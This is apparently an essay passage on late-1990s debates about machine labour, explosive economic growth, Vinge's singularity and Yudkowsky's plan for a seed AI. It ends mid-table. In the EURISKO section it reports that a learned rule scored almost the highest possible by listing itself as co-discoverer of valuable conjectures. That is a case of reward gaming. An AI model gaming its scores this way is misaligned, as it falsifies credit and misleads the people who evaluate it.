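As the price of computers, P, falls, machine workers eventually become a good investment. Investors then buy them until a unit of machine labour earns the same as a unit of ordinary computer. That amount is the yearly rent on a computer, (I − ln′P) × P, where I is the interest rate and ln′ in front of a symbol means its yearly growth rate. Since P is falling, ln′P is negative. The rent covers interest on the purchase price and the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper. A person who can do only what the machine does can't charge more than this rent. With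 a steady interest rate, her wage halves whenever the price of computers halves.

The same change speeds up growth. Under steady growth, other capital grows as fast as output, and computers grow faster by the rate at which their price falls. Before the change, labour grows only as fast as the human population. Afterwards machines supply nearly all of it, so labour grows as fast as computers do. Putting these rates into the first equation and solving for growth in output gives Hanson's formula:

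ln′Y = (ln′A + α̃ ln′H − γ̃ ln′P) / (1 − β − γ̃)

The tildes over α and γ show that these weights change. Before machine workers, α̃ is 0.25 and γ̃ is 0.02. Afterwards, α̃ is 0 and γ̃ is 0.27, because computers have taken over all of labour's weight. In the example, the numerator grows fivefold because the rapid fall in computer prices now counts for much more. The denominator falls by about half because more of the economy's output can be reinvested. Together these changes raise growth about tenfold.

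Hanson also worked out a case in which people still want a real human to provide some services, perhaps for status, so human labour keeps a weight of 0.05. The wage figures follow from his equations.

| | Before machine workers | After, no jobs reserved for humans | After, some jobs reserved for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |
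| Human wages | Rise 2.8% a year | Halve every two years | Rise about 30% a year |

In the last row, human wages collapse or soar depending on whether a twentieth of the economy's demand is for something only people can supply.

Without such demand, how a person fares depends on what she owns. A worker with no investments who earns $40,000 when machine labour takes over would earn $10,000 after four years and $1,250 after ten. Hanson noted that wages might well fall below what a human needs to live. If she also had $1,000 a year to spend from investments, after reinvesting enough to keep her share of the world's capital, that income would grow with output. Her total income would drop to about $16,000 after four years, recover to about $39,000 after eight and exceed $90,000 after ten. Even a small holding would eventually be enough, if she could get through the first several years without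 selling it.

Mike Lorrey read the paper as predicting poverty for everyone. Hanson replied that he had not said this. His result concerned average consumption per intelligence, counting humans and machines together, and was compatible with humans getting all of the consumption or only an equal share per head. He also had not assumed that the machines were slaves. A machine could belong to the investors who had paid for it, or it could own itself and repay them.

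Yudkowsky called the outcome a "Weak Singularity", which he thought improbable, and wrote that such rapid change would shatter national economies and probably end in a war that killed a significant fraction of mankind. Hanson asked how a prediction of war contradicted predictions about growth, wages and population. He added that technology was changing much faster than it had a thousand years earlier, and it wasn't clear that wars had become worse. This is a fair defence of the equations, but the investor in the example gets her $90,000 only if courts, banks and property survive the decade, and the equations don't address whether they would.

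In Hanson's simplest model, machines become able to do every job at once. He then replaced this assumption with a range of jobs, ordered by how large an advantage humans have over computers in each. Computers take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and the border between human and computer jobs moves as computers get cheaper. Suppose the human advantage is three times larger in the job three-quarters of the way along the range than in the job a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years. In the mailing lists' terms, this is a quick soft takeoff. Over that time the return on a computer falls to a quarter of what it was, while the human advantage at the border triples, so the wage ends at about three-quarters of its starting level.

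To simplify his model, Hanson assumed that capital never wears out, factories deliver new machines instantly, investors can always move their money to the best return, and no new kinds of jobs appear. The assumption with the largest effect is that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of what happens in the economy. In his model, even machines that do all the world's work, including its research, don't speed up technological progress or make computer prices fall faster.

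### More workers or better thinkers

Max Rasmussen, a Danish new-media director, had raised the main objection on the list before Hanson announced the model. He thought workers' ability to learn mattered more than their number, and pointed out that a small group of industrial countries held much of the world's wealth and power. Hanson agreed that smarter workers were contributing more to growth than larger populations were. But he was looking for something that could greatly change the growth rate. Nobody clearly knew how to help people learn much faster, while there was a plausible way to make the number of workers grow much faster.

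Rasmussen then pointed to programming, where good and poor programmers differ by a factor of ten on almost any measure. This doesn't answer Hanson's point. If every worker on Earth became ten times as productive, output would rise tenfold, which is a little over three doublings, or about fifty years of growth at the 1998 rate. Growth would then return to its old pace. To raise the rate for good, quality has to keep improving, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner, as Yudkowsky claimed would happen with a seed AI.

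Hanson's model can represent an AI that thinks better than people only as a larger number of ordinary workers. Human and machine labour are interchangeable in its equations, so a machine that does the work of ten people counts as ten workers. When a list member suggested that machine managers and financial analysts would use capital far better than people do, Hanson answered that cheaper computation already covered this. That answer is reasonable for a machine that does familiar work faster, but much less convincing for one that has ideas no number of ordinary workers would have had. Hanson thought income was the natural measure of intelligence, and income largely fails to distinguish better thinking from more thinking.

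Hanson had a more general reason for doubting that one improvement could transform everything. As he later explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a tractor has thousands of parts, and a huge gain in one of them usually improves the tractor only a little. Further gains in the same part help even less. If intelligence is one input among many, then even with brilliant software, an economy's growth is still limited by its mines, power stations and roads.

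Hanson also deliberately treated technological progress as fixed. When Doug Bailey asked on the list why he hadn't used a model in which growth itself drives technology, Hanson replied that such models make large changes in growth easier to produce, and that he didn't want anyone to accuse him of rigging the result. He called his estimate conservative.

The paper includes one variation of the kind Bailey wanted. Technology improves with everything the economy has produced so far, and computers get cheaper as more of them accumulate. Hanson tuned this version to give the familiar 16-year doubling time, then let machines take over a little of labour's weight. When that weight falls from 0.25 to 0.241, output doubles every 13 months. When it falls to 0.24, a drop of only one twenty-fifth, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate keeps rising. Yudkowsky's argument has a similar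 threshold, where each gain has to produce another at least as large. The exact figure means little, because with Hanson's settings the equation multiplies any change in the weight of computers about ninefold. But the variation shows that he had partly assumed "ordinary" growth. His equations gave fast, steady growth when technology came from outside the economy, but the growth rate kept rising when enough of it came from within.

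### Growth in jumps

Hanson's evidence from history didn't require any theory of machine intelligence. The economic historian Brad De Long had estimated world output back to a million years B.C. from population figures, on the grounds that for most of history nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised through 2000, Hanson (1998) replaced the oldest of these figures with newer ones and extended the series to two million years B.C., giving him 54 data points.

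He treated the series as several economies growing side by side, each at its own constant rate. A faster one begins too small to notice, eventually overtakes the rest, and then largely determines the world's growth rate. One version of the model adds the economies together. The version he preferred also lets them help or replace each other, combining an old economy x with a new one y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which is plain addition when a is 1. The switch between them is abrupt when a is large and very gradual when a is near zero. He estimated a at 2.4 for farming, which fits the fact that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, and at 0.094 for industry, perhaps because industry improved farming and farming freed workers for industry.

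| Period of growth | Doubling time, simple addition | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed period from about 1730 | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson included the growth of animal brains, though it isn't economic growth, because it had to come before an economy. In the preferred version, each period grew between about 140 and 250 times faster than the one before. If the next jump is similar, dividing the latest doubling time of 6.3 years by the three past ratios gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. With a two-week doubling time, output would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson expected such growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most. In his illustration, the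 change first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson's forecast became more extreme as he worked on it. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, his June announcement to the list, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson (2000) gives a doubling time in days, though he writes that the evidence suggests this only "weakly". Simple addition still gave him a range of under three weeks to four years in 2000, so the narrow estimate came largely from his choice of formula. That estimate also starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, a growth rate the world had never reached. Output was doubling about every 15 years at the time, and 6.3 years was his estimate of where a slow transition to industry was heading.

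He tested both versions by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and predicting growth over the following century. The actual increase was 37-fold. Simple addition predicted 35-fold, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of industry too late. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. His calculations put the next jump in 2032, 2066, 2072 or 2120, depending on the version and on what he assumed past periods had in common, and some put it in the past.

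With only three earlier jumps, other readings of the same history are possible. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes growth that has sped up on average as the economy has grown, rather than staying constant within each period. Hanson had tried a smooth curve of this kind, but it reached infinite output in 2004 and fitted the data worse than his own versions, with an average error of 10 per cent against less than 2 per cent. A simple curve would be expected to fit less closely, though, because it has fewer adjustable numbers. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he proposed checking whether the long hunting period was one stretch of steady growth, and acknowledged that the data for it are poor.

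In a 2004 post to extropy-chat, Finney noted a tension between these forecasts and another of Hanson's papers. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had argued that a technology could start explosive growth only by greatly raising the return on marginal investment worldwide, and that a single invention was unlikely to do this quickly. Finney asked how this fitted with the claim that uploads or some other computer technology could start a new period of growth. The machine-intelligence model provides a possible answer. An extra factory earns little without workers, which holds down returns in every industry. An investor who could buy the workers along with the factory would no longer face that limit. But in Hanson's main example, output would then double every 18 months, still about forty times slower than doubling every two weeks.

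## The 1998 dispute over whether growth would explode

In July 1998, about two months before Hanson announced his model of machine workers, two other Extropians told him that people couldn't say anything about a world that contains minds far beyond their own. If they were right, growth forecasts like his would not be useful.

### Whether anything could be predicted

Dan Clemmensen, who expected the first superintelligence to be a person and a computer working together, thought that no one could assign a probability to anything it might do, unless the laws of physics ruled the act out. He was therefore more interested in forecasts up to its arrival than in forecasts of what came later. Hanson replied on 16 July that the claim, taken literally, seemed "clearly false", and asked what Clemmensen meant. Clemmensen said he could think of no reasonable way to defend any particular forecast. Hanson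 pointed out that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could. Clemmensen answered that for the black hole he could consult the literature or an expert.

Hanson asked Eugene Leitl, who sided with Clemmensen, whether forecasts about 2098 made in 1998 were no more accurate than those made in 1898. "Essentially, yes," Leitl replied, if the singularity came before 2098. Hanson objected that a forecaster can do better than an ancestor without ruling anything out, just by giving a higher probability to what actually happens. Clemmensen accepted this but found it unhelpful. He argued that somebody in 1898, such as Mark Twain, would have considered only futures run by humans. People in 1998 knew to include other futures but had no way to choose among the possibilities, which Clemmensen described as a "uniform probability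 distribution".

A uniform distribution depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. If the two outcomes are that a superintelligence leaves humans alone or interferes with them, each gets 50 per cent. If interference is split into helping and harming, being left alone gets only 33 per cent. Even a forecaster who claims to know nothing has to decide which outcomes to count separately. Hanson was therefore right that Clemmensen's claim couldn't be literally true, although this doesn't make anyone's forecast good.

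Clemmensen had a better objection to Hanson's particular forecasts. Hanson had offered his own paper as a mathematical prediction about behaviour after the singularity. Clemmensen replied that the paper assumed there would be more than one superintelligence and that they would want to expand, whereas a superintelligence might conclude from introspection that they would all prefer to merge. Hanson also held that banking experts already knew things relevant to banking after the singularity, and Clemmensen guessed that a lone superintelligence would have no use for banks. Economics describes competition and trade among many agents, so it is much less useful if only one agent matters.

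Hanson also denied that there was any date beyond which people knew nothing. He told Leitl on 22 July that prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks, whatever the starting date. That alone gave no reason to expect a point at which prediction suddenly failed.

Hal Finney responded to a popular analogy that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects, so people would understand nothing about posthumans, just as insects understand nothing about people. He posted his reply on 21 July and reposted it in September. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, but their instincts contain a working model of the world, so the fair test is whether that model also works on humans. He argued that it largely does. Butterflies avoid large animals, and it is sensible for them to avoid people, since some people try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans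 successfully without predicting the full range of human behaviour. Finney (1998) concluded that people might likewise draw simple conclusions about posthumans, perhaps from the principles of selection and evolution that Hanson used.

Finney's argument defeats the claim that a large gap in intelligence makes all prediction impossible, but it gives less reason to think people could acquire a working model of superintelligences. Insects acquired their model of humans through natural selection, as those with worse instincts died. People would have no such experience of superintelligences before the first one arrived. Insects' instincts also fail when humans do something new, such as spraying insecticide.

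Other members proposed different analogies. Gerhard Kessell-Haak preferred chimpanzees, which have complex social lives and a simple sense of self. James Ganong compared people before the singularity to children trying to understand adults, and concluded that they could say nothing meaningful about what lay beyond it. Hanson drew the opposite conclusion because nearly all children learn to understand adults. But children manage this partly because their brains mature, so the comparison is more reassuring for people who expect to be enhanced than for those who will stay as they are.

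### Vinge and his critics

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity covered too much to get anywhere, so he organised a discussion of one person's version. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the list on 17 August that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's concept. Thirteen had done so, including Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, and the physicist Michael Nielsen. Hanson later published the full list of invitations in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. It also included I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian. None of them contributed a comment, so Hanson was the only economist among the thirteen.

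An anthology reprinted eight of the comments in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). The reprint omits the comment by Yudkowsky, the keenest advocate of a sudden takeoff.

Vinge answered all thirteen. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. He didn't mean that anything would become infinite. People had usually told him that human-level machines were impossible, but these critics mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He was still drawn to the strong form of that claim, but he increasingly found a milder view plausible. A superhuman's conscious self might be no deeper than a person's, with a vastly more complicated unconscious.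 From outside, it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he considered much safer. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each believing that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. As their spies reported on the other side's progress, both would take larger and larger risks. He thought this might cause human extinction.

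The open discussion began on 6 September. The next day, in *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) asked participants to choose a few central issues, clarify their claims before debating them, and offer evidence instead of declaring beliefs. In a separate post that day, written as a participant, Hanson identified timing as the central issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might appear, and transform the world beyond imagining, sometime in the next billion years. Vinge expected the AI within decades and the transformation within a few years after that.

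Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests designs by letting creatures live or die. Humans can imagine what would happen, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers that ran such simulations faster still might speed up progress by a similar amount. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors bring faster progress, and he cited two facts against it. Progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century earlier, even though human brains ran no faster. It had hardly sped up in the century since, while computers had become enormously faster.

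Finney suggested that there was a threshold and that the world's computing power was still too small to matter. On existing trends, it would exceed all human brainpower within a few decades. If computers then had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a factor of millions. Hanson replied that even on this view, computing power would double only about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That growth would still be several times faster than the world economy's.

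Yudkowsky's simpler explanation was that the speed of past computers hadn't mattered because they weren't intelligent. This accounts for Hanson's second fact, but it also means that the history of computing can't show how much speed will matter once computers are intelligent. Hanson asked Yudkowsky where his estimates came from, if not from analogy with other cases in which intelligence had grown. "I designed the thing," Yudkowsky replied, meaning the seed AI described in his essay. Hanson could examine the design, but it couldn't provide the missing evidence because nobody had built the AI.

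### A calculation that reaches infinity in four years

In a post on 18 September, Hanson quoted a calculation from Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", the nearest thing he had found to a coherent argument for explosive growth. The post survives in the selection by Finney and colleagues.

Yudkowsky started from a steady doubling of computer speed every two years, which would produce human-equivalent computers around 2035. If these computers then took over the work of designing faster ones, their first doubling would take two years, as it would for human researchers. They would then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work would take one calendar year, and the doubling after that would take six months.

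If each doubling takes a fraction q of the time the previous one took, the number of years needed for an endless series of doublings is

T = 2 + 2q + 2q² + 2q³ + … = 2 / (1 − q), for q below 1.

In Yudkowsky's calculation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (q = ½), so T is four years and computing power becomes infinite around 2039. In ordinary exponential growth q is 1, so every doubling takes two years, the sum of the doubling times has no limit, and computing power is finite on every date. The total would still be finite if the doubling time shrank more slowly than in Yudkowsky's calculation. With a reduction of only 10 per cent at each step, the series would end after 20 years.

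q stays at ½ only if each doubling requires no more thinking than the one before and nothing except thinking takes time. If each doubling requires twice as much thinking as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and q returns to 1. Building chip factories could also slow the process. The table compares Yudkowsky's case with a hypothetical one in which every doubling includes six months of construction, however fast the researchers think.

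| Speed relative to the first human-equivalent computers | Years needed, Yudkowsky's calculation | Years needed, with six months of construction per doubling | Years needed, ordinary exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 8 times | 3.5 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 32 times | 3.9 | 5.4 | 10 |
| About 1,000 times | Just under 4 | 8 | 20 |
| About a million times | Just under 4 | 13 | 40 |

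When construction is included, the doubling time falls and levels off near six months. Growth is then exponential again and never reaches infinity, though a million-fold increase in 13 years would still be far faster than any in the history of computing.

### Hanson's evidence from past doublings

Hanson couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant that the rate of improvement depends on all human thinking or only on thinking about computer research, so he answered both versions. Against the first, he pointed out that the human population grew for a very long time while computer hardware didn't improve at all. The population had also tripled since 1930, so if the rate of improvement were proportional to population, the doubling time should have fallen to a third of its 1930 value, but it hadn't.

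Hanson was also skeptical of the narrower version. He believed that doubling times hadn't followed the number of hardware researchers over the previous half century, though he asked whether anybody had figures. He doubted that a large number of computer researchers in 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling their number in 1999 would halve the doubling time.

This evidence is about how many people do research, while Yudkowsky's calculation is about how fast each of them thinks. A thousand engineers working at once duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, which a single engineer thinking a thousand times faster would not do. Hanson's evidence therefore doesn't directly refute the calculation, but it casts doubt on the assumption that each doubling needs the same amount of thought. If the industry kept adding researchers and the doubling time stayed the same,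 either the new researchers contributed little or the work was getting harder. Hanson had argued in his written comment that the work was getting harder, observing that computer tools had made engineers "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback. He wrote that it wasn't a plausible scenario, because he had no justification for continuing the doubling forever or for giving AIs exactly human abilities. But he regarded it as a "least-case argument", since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He expected progress to be faster with those included.

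Yudkowsky's calculation doesn't set a minimum speed, because it leaves out harder problems and construction time, either of which can keep q from staying below 1. It does support a more modest claim he made in the same reply. Most people would agree that the world could become unrecognisable in a million years and object mainly to its happening soon, but once AIs do the research, human experience of how long progress takes is no longer a reliable guide. Neither Hanson nor Sullivan refuted this claim, but it leaves open whether progress would be ten times faster or a million times faster.

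Yudkowsky's argument also relied on his own ability. Given a computer as powerful as a human brain and help on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could build an AI with transhuman scientific and technical ability within five years. With substantially less computing power, he would need perhaps ten. He thought a large part of the 1998 internet would provide enough computing power, and concluded that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". List members had little way to evaluate this claim, since the evidence for it was his confidence in a design he hadn't tried.

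### Chips and companies already in the loop

In reply to Yudkowsky's calculation, Damien Sullivan pointed out that chip design was already a feedback loop, and that its results were merely exponential. He also thought it misleading to compare the world's total computing power with the total power of human brains, because brains spend most of their effort on seeing, hearing, talking and office politics. He thought the useful comparison was between the thought an Intel engineer could give to a design and the power of the chips on the engineer's desk. In Sullivan's crude model, a designer comes up with ideas, evaluates them and remembers them. Paper had taken over part of the remembering and computers part of the evaluating, which left the brain more time for ideas.

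A decade later, Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years earlier or ten years later. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen or seventeen, because computing power wasn't the main limit on their work. If so, the loop that Sullivan described was too weak to show what would happen when computers replaced the engineers themselves. But Yudkowsky had no data from Intel and acknowledged that he couldn't really answer the question.

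Sullivan also argued that superhuman intelligence already existed in the form of companies and markets. He had heard that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747, yet firms could build one. He compared Western economies to an ocean of minds linked by language, writing and prices. Thirty years earlier, some of those minds had organised themselves to put people on the Moon, then disbanded and moved on to other work. Sullivan expected direct links between brains to transform individual lives, but to make organisations more efficient without fundamentally changing how they worked. An economist might record only a modest rise in national output.

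Companies show that a group can accomplish things beyond any member's understanding without runaway growth. But companies are made of people, who take years to train and think at the same speed however well their employer organises them. A company that could make its staff think faster would be a closer precedent for a seed AI.

Mike Lorrey thought the singularity would never arrive because it was the horizon of what an observer could imagine, which would recede as people became more intelligent. Vinge accepted this for people who were themselves enhanced, but doubted that they would remain the same people. He wrote that a child could be described as an enhanced embryo, but that the change is so great that the description seems wrong.

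### Vinge's ranking and Hanson's surrender

On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge ranked the possible outcomes from most to least likely. Vinge put no numbers on them and called betting on the question "really foolish".

1. A very hard takeoff among large numbers of small, networked processors.
2. No singularity, because programmers never get beyond conventional software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
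3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which society and its machines gradually become a single superhuman organism.

Vinge expected the Metaman route to be very gentle. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought it had happened centuries earlier. Sullivan was now making a similar argument about firms.

The two most likely outcomes in Vinge's list are nearly opposites. He had explained the second in his reply to the commentators, using what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". In that scenario, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Twenty doublings make the hardware about a million times more powerful but add only twenty equal steps to what the software can do. Every attempt at a larger system would fail because of its complexity. Vinge didn't claim this was a true law, and he admitted he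 hadn't defined the effectiveness of software.

Hanson answered Vinge's message with "O.K. Uncle", an American expression for giving up. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to support it. He now thought Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and was unwilling to defend his dramatic opinions about when they would come and how fast.

Hanson's criticism was too harsh about the arrival of superhuman intelligence, because Vinge had named signs to look for. Vinge thought that if programmers of very powerful computers turned to unpredictable, biological methods, a singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. If programming stayed deterministic, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. Lasting technological unemployment would be another sign of an approaching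 singularity. But Hanson was right about the speed of what followed. Vinge supported his expectation of a very fast transition only with the analogy to evolution, which doesn't show whether a takeoff would last days or decades.

Hanson had chosen Vinge's version so that the singularity would not be an "elephant" that meant something different to everyone. Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake and wanted to discuss "*Earth's* Singularity", which in his view Vinge had noticed, not invented. He also thought Vinge's statements were too abstract to debate until somebody turned them into a specific model. Hanson agreed that they needed a specific model. He found Yudkowsky's too unusual to stand in for Vinge's, though it did give critics something definite to attack.

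By 18 September, Hanson was describing Yudkowsky as the only person there willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky named Moravec and Drexler as allies. Hanson asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent analysis that had gone through editorial review. He also wanted precise meanings for "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining", and later dismissed one of Yudkowsky's posts as "suggestive prose". Peter McCluskey, another of the thirteen commentators, doubted that more than half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's criteria for an informed believer, and suspected that none of them had encountered informed disagreement.

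Yudkowsky parodied the debate in biblical verses. In the parody, the singularity appears to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and a "cognitive engineer", and each describes it in the terms of his profession. Mitchell Porter announced that he had listed the possibilities and flipped a coin to settle what would happen.

Nielsen returned to the subject more cautiously years later in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He thought a reasonable person could assign a probability of anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent to human-level machines bootstrapping themselves to much greater intelligence. Someone who chose a higher figure would be ignoring possible unknown bottlenecks, and someone who chose a lower one would need some deep insight into why the process was impossible.

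Yudkowsky eventually accepted much of Hanson's complaint about the missing analysis. In a later paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he wrote that very little had been done to analyze Good's intelligence explosion formally. He said the key issue was how much additional thinking a mind gains when it invests its thinking in better hardware or algorithms. In the 1998 calculation, that return determines whether q stays below 1.

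## The plan to reach superintelligence through an AI industry

In 1998, Yudkowsky claimed that he could build a transhuman AI within about five years if he had help on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but nobody offered it. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he made public on 1 January 2000, proposed getting that help from the software industry. Volunteers and companies would develop useful, unglamorous AI for their own reasons, and a small nonprofit would turn the result into a seed AI.

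He dated the idea to the hours before dawn on 28 April 1999, when he saw a route from a programming language he was designing to a program that could rewrite itself. In June Yudkowsky told the list that he had started to map "an incremental path" from the existing software industry to the seed AI he had described in 1998. He worked backwards from the seed AI, asking what would have to exist before each step. In chronological order, the steps are:

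1. A nonprofit pays a few programmers to build a basic AI framework and a new programming language, and releases both as open source, so that anyone can use and change them.
2. Programmers adopt them because they make software cheaper to write, debug and maintain.
3. Companies build products on the framework, and their profits attract more companies and volunteers.
4. Improvements return to the shared framework, which gets better at understanding programs, including its own.
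5. The nonprofit develops the best version into a seed AI and rents a supercomputer to run it.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to bring a devastating war. He thought only an industry growing as fast as the web had could build the AI in time.

### Why one team would not be enough

Yudkowsky argued that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. A team working alone would use up its money writing and testing a few simple algorithms and the tools needed to write them. He thought earlier AI researchers had expected a few simple principles to be enough because nothing more complicated would have run on their computers. His model for an AI industry was the web, where small groups designed the protocols and millions of people supplied the content.

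This was also his reason for refusing venture capital. He assumed that investors would insist on owning the design, which would leave the project with ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. If a full-time developer works 40 hours a week, the volunteers would each have to average only about 22 minutes a week to match the other nine developers. But that calculation leaves out the work of checking and combining a thousand people's contributions, which is considerable when nobody knows how the finished program should work.

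Yudkowsky hoped some programmers would join simply to build an AI and save the world, but he didn't intend to rely on this, so the early versions had to be useful.

### Aicore and Flare

He called the framework *Aicore*. It would supply general abilities, such as planning towards a goal and working out causes, and other programmers would add modules for particular subjects, which he called "domdules", short for domain modules. Each domdule had to represent things in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts related to a purpose, and invent designs to achieve a goal. For example, a domdule for source code might notice that a program uses a number before setting it, understand that this makes an invoice come out wrong, and invent the code to fix it.

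In the first version, a person would write the detection functions and attach standard labels to link them to the rest of the system. Each subject would therefore need a lot of careful programming before Aicore reduced the amount of programming required. Yudkowsky wasn't sure how well two modules would work together if neither author knew about the other's module, and he expected the answer to shape the whole industry.

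*Flare* was the plan's programming language. Singularity Institute (2001), its description for programmers, calls it "annotative", meaning that people and programs can attach notes to any part of a program without breaking the rest. Flare would do this by storing programs and data in XML, a format of nested, labelled elements. For example, a programmer might mark one figure as dollars and another as yen, and a debugging tool could warn when a program added them. An AI written in Flare could annotate and alter its own code in the same way.

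Seed AI depended more directly on Aicore, but Yudkowsky wanted to spend the first money on Flare. Flare was easier to explain, he could hand it to another programmer, and an early success would bring the nonprofit contacts and credibility. Later versions of the language would have Aicore built in, so that programmers could assume the computer had some common sense.

### Debugging as a first product

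Yudkowsky called his commercial approach "mundane AI". Investors had repeatedly lost money on programs meant to replace human experts, and he thought AI should start as an unobtrusive tool for programmers. He saw source code as the natural starting point because people are poorly equipped to read it. Working on code was also a step towards a program that could improve itself.

He believed the market was large because, by his figure, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States. That figure overstates the market for a debugger, since it includes spending on computers, which a better debugger doesn't make cheaper. But the choice of programming as an early market looks good in hindsight. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February 2026,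 nine months after its release. Because a private company sells Claude Code, its success isn't evidence that an open-source project could have started the industry in 2000.

Yudkowsky also wanted the products to keep hardware improving. The cost of a chip factory kept doubling, and he worried that people would stop buying faster computers if word processors no longer needed them. Software that became noticeably more capable on better hardware, as Deep Blue had at chess, would give them a reason to upgrade. Their purchases would pay for the factories that made chips for supercomputers, and a supercomputer would eventually run the seed AI.

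### Eurisko as the precedent

Yudkowsky cited Lenat's EURISKO as evidence that a program of this kind could be useful. He called it the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". He considered an AI promising if it did at least one thing no human had done, because it might then make money. He credited EURISKO with doing this in fields from games to chip design, and thought that matching it would be enough for Aicore's first stages.

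EURISKO's best-known result came from Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. Lenat used the program to design fleets for the national tournament, which he won in 1981 and 1982. By his own account, he regularly went through its output, removing rules he thought bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and EURISKO about 40 per cent. He also found that one of the program's new rules had earned almost the highest possible score by listing itself as a co-discoverer whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

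EURISKO is therefore good evidence that an expert and a program working together could find designs that other people had missed. It is much weaker evidence for an AI industry, because the expert, Lenat, had written the program and supervised it closely. A company using Aicore for cash-flow analysis would not have had Lenat to throw out the bad rules. Other programmers couldn't find out how much they could do with EURISKO because its source code wasn't available.

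Yudkowsky regarded EURISKO as the only real attempt at a whole artificial mind, and found this "oddly comforting" because it meant there was no long record of failure. There was also little record of success, since EURISKO was a single attempt and its gains ran out.

### Dates and the hardest step

Yudkowsky called his development times "wild guesses". They count from the day he handed the design of Flare to someone else.

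| Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|
| First open-source release of Flare | 6 to 12 months |
| Flare stable enough for AI work | 1 to 2 years |
| Flare has a community that sustains itself | 1 to 3 years |
| Aicore runs and "does something cool" | 2 to 3 years |
| First Aicore release fit for businesses | About a year after that |
| Aicore has a substantial number of users | At least 4 years |

That left about six years before his target date of 2010. He thought detailed schedules would be pointless, but he described the stages. Copies of Aicore around the world would share what they had learned through a "Planetary AI Pool", so that one person's word processor could use improvements learned by a stranger's. He worried that the pool might collect every easy improvement in its first two days and then produce nothing, which would give companies no reason to keep taking part. Aicore would then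 become the self-optimising compiler that Clemmensen had suggested, and its modules would learn to connect to each other without human help. Finally, a dedicated project would build *Elisson*, the seed AI, and might rent the hardware for "a few days and a couple of million bucks".

The industry would contribute least to the last step. A seed AI needed "a fundamental spark of creativity", and Yudkowsky wasn't sure that even the most advanced Aicore would have it. Companies can sell debuggers and accounting programs that lack it, so they have little financial reason to look for it. He answered that once businesses ran on Aicore, even small advances from the Elisson project would make money immediately. This is plausible for advances that improve existing products, but the project might work on creativity for years before it had anything to sell.

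### Money, patents and control

Yudkowsky planned for the nonprofit, which he called the Singularity Institute, to grow as donations allowed. He warned that even the order of magnitude of his figures might be wrong.

| Funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
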